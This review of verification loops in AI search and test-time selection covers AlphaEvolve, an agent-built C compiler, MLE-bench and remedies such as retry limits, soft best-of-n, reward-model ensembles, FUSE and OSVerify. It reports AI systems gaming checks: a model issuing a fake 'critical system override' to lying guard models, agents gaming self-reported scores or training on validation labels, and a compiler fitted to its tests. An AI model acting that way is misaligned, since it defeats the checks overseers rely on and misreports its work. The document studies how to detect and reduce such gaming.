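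For other problems, the researchers could use proof instead of sampling. AlphaEvolve found small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over finite number systems. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas for their sizes, and the researchers compared these with the actual sizes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a Lean proof. The four-dimensional case was too hard for AlphaProof and had no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. Some results still depend on a numerical tolerance. For point sets on a sphere, the researchers accepted any configuration with an error below 10⁻⁸ and left a rigorous certificate to future work.

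The paper's most detailed example is a logic puzzle in which three guards stand before three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind a particular door. The player may ask two yes/no questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to play the game, and cheap language models played the guards. The program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

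Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that in theory wins $110 every time. The strategy scored only $83 because the cheap models could not reliably follow its convoluted questions. Simpler wording raised the score to $94. The language model then generated the idea of attacking the simulation instead of playing by the rules. A question that told the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one scored $98, and one that announced a fake system error scored $103. Finally, a fake "critical system override" that ordered every guard to tell the truth scored the full $110.

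The last version was a deliberate exploit by the definition used earlier, since the model had described both the weakness and its plan to use it. But the check had also pushed the search toward an exploit by scoring a correct solution lower than a wrong one. A check that wrongly rejects good work can encourage gaming even when an accurate check could have been passed without it. *ImpossibleBench* created the same pressure on purpose, with tests that no correct program could pass.

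*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later AlphaEvolve paper, accordingly lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics first among the tasks left to the mathematician.

### A compiler built by 16 agents

The compiler that led Carlini to call for a nearly perfect verifier is a larger and more successful case. The agents built it in two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini reports that it can build a bootable version of the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including a notoriously demanding one from GCC, the standard open-source compiler.

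Much of this depended on improving the checks as the work went on. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he had the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, as a reference, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection. This let different agents work on different files.

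The compiler cannot produce code compact enough for an early stage of booting on x86 processors, so it uses GCC for that stage, which Carlini calls cheating. Its optimised code also runs more slowly than GCC's code with all optimisation turned off.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He writes that several design choices suggest the compiler was optimised to pass tests rather than to build the general abstractions a human would. He expects it to generalise poorly beyond its test suite and thinks its bug reports support this. He still calls it real progress and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Willison (2026) also describes him as generally impressed.

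Lattner criticizes how the code is built, but a design can look fitted to its tests for other reasons. He himself stresses that language models reproduce familiar patterns from their training data. After the compiler reached 99% on its test suite, Carlini assigned agents to make particular open-source projects compile, including SQLite and Redis. Success on those projects shows that the agents reached their targets, but it is weaker evidence about programs they had never tried. Carlini reports that the compiler builds many projects but not all. This fits Lattner's expectation but doesn't establish what caused the weakness.

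### Anecdotes and rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of gaming can happen. The creatures and the program repairs also show that it can happen without a model that has aims or habits. But most of the cases don't show how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, and researchers whose experiments had gone to plan had no reason to reply. Georgiev and colleagues don't say on how many of their 67 problems the system found a loophole. The published accounts of the CUDA Engineer give no total, only "a number of cases".

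The program-repair studies do give rates, but the tools they tested made crude edits and had almost no chance of repairing many of the defects. Those rates don't carry over to modern coding agents, which solve most of their tasks properly.

With language models, a case report also does not show whether a trained habit or the search itself produced the gaming. Separating the two would require at least a full record of the candidates, including the rejected ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* is a step towards measuring the rates of gaming that case reports lack. It covers thousands of runs in which three frontier models, in five agent set-ups, optimised graphics kernels and other algorithms, and it uses held-out realistic tasks to test whether gains on the proxy score are real.

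### Research agents and the validation score

The effect is easier to measure in agents that do machine-learning research, because the field already uses separate data for choosing a model and for judging it. The agent trains a model, scores it on a validation set, decides what to change, and repeats. It then submits the model with the best validation score, and that model is judged on a hidden test set.

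In 2025, Toledo and colleagues measured how the method of choosing a final submission affects results on MLE-bench, a benchmark of data-science competitions in which agents can win medals. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports their finding that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The candidates were the same either way, so the agents had often produced a better model than the one they submitted.

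According to *AIRA_2*, the gap arose because some agents gamed their self-reported scores and because the agents used the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the winner, which leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. Noise in running the experiments also makes the scores less reliable.

The 9 to 13 points probably overstate the damage from overfitting. Test scores also decide the medals, so choosing by test score benefits from luck on the test set. Even if an agent had produced several equally good models and never reused its validation data, choosing by test score would still win more medals than choosing by validation score. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what a better selection method could recover.

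Repeated use of a validation set also does less harm in practice than it could in theory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks which property of ordinary machine-learning research keeps the gap between validation and true performance small, and links the answer to compression. A standard calculation shows why the amount of information matters. Suppose that after each trial the agent learns only whether its new model beat the previous best. After T trials there are at most 2^T possible sequences of answers, so an agent that otherwise behaves predictably can end with at most 2^T different models. With 95% probability, the final model's accuracy on a validation set of n examples then exceeds its true accuracy by no more than

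√((T ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n))

For 100 trials, the worst-case limit on the gap is 2.7 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 19 points with 1,000, so a search that is safe on a large validation set can be unreliable on a small one. Typical gaps should be smaller, but even a small gap can matter in a competition because entries near a medal threshold often have very similar scores.

The limit applies only if the agent learns about the validation set through these answers alone. An agent that can open the validation file and train on its labels, as a few did in the flight-delay experiment, gets far more than one bit per trial.

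## Remedies that have been tested

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. This reduces the number of wrong outputs that a loop delivers and keeps the loop from spending most of its tries on tasks the generator can't do. A limit works with any check and needs no extra computation, but it loses correct outputs that a later try would have found.

### Limiting attempts at a pass/fail check

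Let q be the probability that an output accepted on the next try would be correct. If a correct acceptance is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the average gain from accepting an output is q − (1 − q)c. This is negative when q is below c/(1 + c), the earlier threshold for stopping. That threshold ignores the computation each try uses. If that computation is worth k and each try passes with probability s, the loop should stop when s(q − (1 − q)c) falls below k.

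The difficulty lies in estimating q. An operator with labelled tasks can run the loop on them and record how often the outputs accepted on each try are correct. Without labels, the operator has to assume something about how hard the tasks are. Rao and colleagues treated every base rate as equally likely, which made the odds that an output accepted on try N is wrong fN to 1. Those odds reach the threshold at

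N = 1/(cf)

If the check accepts 5% of wrong outputs, the limit is 20 tries when accepting a wrong output does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The limit drops to five tries when accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm.

The formula allows too many retries if most tasks are either very easy or very hard. If base rates follow the arcsine distribution, which puts much of its weight near 0 and 1, the odds become f(2N − 1) to 1, and the two limits fall to about ten and three. These are close to the small limits that worked best when Stroebl and colleagues simulated retries on real code. Both versions assume that q falls with every try. If the tasks with the worst tests leave the loop first, q may rise, and the rule would stop the loop just before its acceptances became more reliable.

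Limiting retries does harm when a check is nearly exact. A sound proof checker has f = 0, so the formula sets no limit. If a generator proves a theorem on 1% of its attempts, five tries succeed 5% of the time and 300 tries succeed 95% of the time. A five-try limit would lose nearly all of those proofs without preventing any errors. Even for a check that accepts one wrong output in 10,000, the formula allows 2,500 tries when c is 4. The advice to retry only a few times therefore applies to weak checks, and an operator should measure f before following it.

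### Early stopping for scored outputs

In best-of-n, extra draws do harm differently, by raising the score that an output has to beat. Yano and colleagues turned their turnover scale, n*, into a stopping rule for this case. Calculating n* requires the mean and spread of the scores of correct and wrong outputs, but an operator without labels can't tell the two groups apart. The rule therefore fits two overlapping normal curves to all the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct outputs. If the curve with the lower mean is also wider, the rule calculates n* and stops once the number of draws reaches it, but never before 32 draws.

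With a limit of 8,192 draws, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer draws across four reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the problems classed as reward hacking, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model discussed earlier, it raised final accuracy on these problems from 5% to 9%, compared with 16% at 32 draws. This is probably because n* can lie well past the peak, as in the earlier example. Stopping every problem at 32 draws would have done better on these problems, but overall accuracy would have been 33% instead of 39%.

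The rule can also stop when more draws would help, which happens if wrong outputs have the higher mean and the smaller spread. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in 1.4% of the cases they examined. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point cuts this share to 0.4%, but it also cuts the share of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

### Softer selection

Another approach keeps all the outputs but doesn't always choose the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes picking one of the n outputs with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the output's score and β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If three outputs score 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. Setting β to zero makes all outputs equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n.

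When β is fixed, selection pressure stops growing with n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft selection can make an output at most e^β times as likely as it was in a single draw, however large n is, whereas best-of-n can make it up to n times as likely. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, best-of-n reached an accuracy of 71% at 15 draws and fell to 43% at 10,000. With soft selection in that example, the odds of returning a correct output tend to exp(β − 0.345β²) as n grows. The best setting, β = 1.45, gives an accuracy of 67%, which further draws do not reduce. At β = 2.9, however, accuracy settles at only 50%, so the operator has to tune β instead of n.

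*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm for this tuning. It uses a sample of outputs with both a check score and a measure of true quality to find the setting with the highest expected quality. Collecting those quality measurements takes the most effort. The method relies on true quality having at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, but rare outputs at the very top of the scale could create a second.

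In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision the model proposed 75 possible movements, and a second simulator predicted each result and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into this second simulator. When it made the arm respond too weakly, soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%. When it made the arm respond too strongly, the share rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and when it misplaced objects, the share rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The researchers call the benefit modest, and even these gains are probably slightly overstated, because the best β differed between the three cases and was picked from the same runs that produced the figures.

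When ordinary best-of-n used an error-free simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. This supports searching widely when the check is good. However, soft selection with a faulty simulator completed even more tasks safely. The scoring rule looks only five steps ahead, so even an error-free simulator may overrate some movements, and soft selection may have corrected for this as well as for the simulator's errors.

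### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Reward models tend to be least reliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on, and a larger sample contains more such outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score before choosing the highest. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs from the generator. The network makes larger errors on unusual outputs, so they use its error as the penalty. Training the network requires prompts but no labels.

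The experiments used up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy with selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, while selection by the penalized score reached 81.1%. On MATH-500, the penalty raised final accuracy from 8.5% to 10.1%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, from 1.7% to 11.0%. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model did better still on those two benchmarks, with 11.9% and 22.1%, so the reward model was evidently making selection worse there.

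Part of the gain may come from screening out badly formatted answers, which a simpler check could do. Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the penalized score ranked 996th. That answer lacked the final answer line that the prompt required, so a few lines of code could have rejected it. The penalty also hurts performance on hard tasks, where the generator's usual answer is wrong and the correct one is unusual.

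Ensembles of reward models are an earlier remedy for the same problem. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They drew up to 12,500 outputs per prompt and scored each by the five models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, they saw no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, because one model that badly overrates an output can pull the average up. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model when the labels were noisy.

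*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), however, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' members did. The two results may differ partly because Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a larger reward model, so any error that model shared with the ensemble would have counted as quality.

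The measured gains of ensembles and familiarity penalties aren't comparable, because the studies used different tasks and measures. The penalty roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring, while an ensemble of five multiplies it by five.

### Combining different checks

Better checks reduce wrong acceptances from every route because they lower the false-accept rate, f. Combining several checks can lower f, but only if the checks wrongly accept different outputs. If 5% of wrong outputs pass every available check, combining those checks can't bring f below 5%. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, precision then can't exceed 69%, even if the checks accept every correct output.

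Khattar and colleagues observed this limit when they allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Increasing the number of candidates from five to 75 still raised the number of unsafe choices from 95 to 161, because each involved a violation that the simulator had failed to predict. A second filter based on the same predictions would have caught none of them.

Operators also need to know which checks to trust. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimate this without any labelled data, from how often the checks agree. Suppose that checks i and j give pass/fail verdicts and that, among correct outputs and among wrong ones, their errors are independent. The covariance of their verdicts is then

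C_ij = p(1 − p)(τ_i − f_i)(τ_j − f_j)

With three checks, C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃ equals p(1 − p)(τ₁ − f₁)². Repeating this for the other two checks shows how well each of the three separates correct outputs from wrong ones, relative to the others. The calculation can't distinguish a good check from one that is reliably wrong, so it also assumes that most of the checks are better than chance.

Real checks violate the independence assumption, and an older method that relied on it did worse than a plain average of the scores in seven of ten settings. FUSE first adjusts each check's acceptance threshold to make the verdicts look as independent as possible. It then uses the estimated accuracies to give each output a provisional label and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those labels.

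FUSE's benefit varied widely between benchmarks. On GPQA, with 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 33 checks, a random answer was right 42.9% of the time, the answer with the best average score 60.1%, and FUSE's choice 66.8%. On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark, with 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the figures were 52.1%, 51.4% and 54.3%. On a set of olympiad problems where the checks were nearly independent, FUSE only matched the best average score. Lee and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the cost of running many different models.

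### Checks that search for errors

Asking one judge the same question many times soon stops helping, because the judge keeps missing the same kinds of errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead use the extra computation to look for specific errors. They aim to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share, such as 5%, of the correct ones. This suits work in which correct solutions are rare and an expert will review whatever passes.

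OSVerify splits a mathematical solution into parts and subparts, then asks a model to look for errors in the whole solution and in each piece. A second step takes one alleged error at a time and asks, usually 16 times, whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if enough of these answers confirm any single error. Most of the gain comes from this second step, because judging a specific alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof.

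The table shows the false-accept rate for the open model gpt-oss-120b when each method could reject at most 5% of correct solutions. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

| Benchmark | Repeated votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 31% | 15% | 17% |
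| FirstProof-Eval | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions reviewers had to read by 46%, and by 57% after training. On FirstProof-Eval, it beat repeated voting at every computing budget tested. But Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation, so the 5% limit may not hold on new ones. More than a third of the wrong research-level solutions still passed, although the researchers had deliberately chosen fairly weak models.

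With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected, so a strict search for errors can also reject work whose result is right. OSVerify also served as the check for an agent that proved three open conjectures, and experts confirmed the proofs. However, a loop that passes OSVerify's error reports to the generator is making feedback retries, so f could rise from one attempt to the next. The benchmark tests used fixed sets of solutions, so they don't measure whether f rises.

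### A check held back until the end

A generator can learn from feedback how to pass a check only if the loop reveals something about that check. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. A compromise is to use some tests freely in the loop and run others only once, on the output the loop has accepted.

That first use gives an unbiased estimate, because nothing in the loop depended on the hidden tests. Let h be the share of accepted outputs that pass the second check, and let τ₂ and f₂ be its true-accept and false-accept rates among outputs that passed the first. Since h = qτ₂ + (1 − q)f₂, the precision of the loop is

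q = (h − f₂)/(τ₂ − f₂)

In the example where half of accepted outputs are correct, a second check that passes 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones would pass 50% of the accepted outputs. The formula then correctly gives a precision of 50%.

Now suppose the loop also retries when an output fails the second check. Every delivered output has then passed both checks, so h is 100% regardless of quality, and the formula gives an impossible precision of 112.5%. The second check is still useful as a filter, raising true precision from 50% to 90% if retries are independent, but the operator now needs a third check to measure precision. If the generator also sees why the second check rejected its work, f₂ may rise.

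This problem also arises, more slowly, when developers use one hidden set of tasks to compare many versions of a system. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied how many questions developers can use such a set to answer before the answers become misleading. The number grows exponentially with the size of the set, n, if all the questions are fixed in advance, but the answers can become unreliable after roughly n questions if each question may depend on the exact answers to earlier ones.

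Their remedy, the reusable holdout, compares a system's score on an open set with its score on the hidden one. If the two are close, it returns the open score. Otherwise it returns the hidden score plus random noise. The total number of questions can then again be exponential in n, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only with about n². In one experiment, the labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples to choose variables got an apparent accuracy of about 63%, while the reusable holdout reported about 50%.

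These guarantees assume that the hidden examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. They suit a benchmark of thousands of tasks much better than 20 hand-written tests for one program, where even a few rounds of feedback can reveal most of what the tests cover. Holding tests back also leaves fewer to guide the loop. In program-repair experiments by Smith and colleagues, tools produced worse patches when they had fewer of the instructor's tests.
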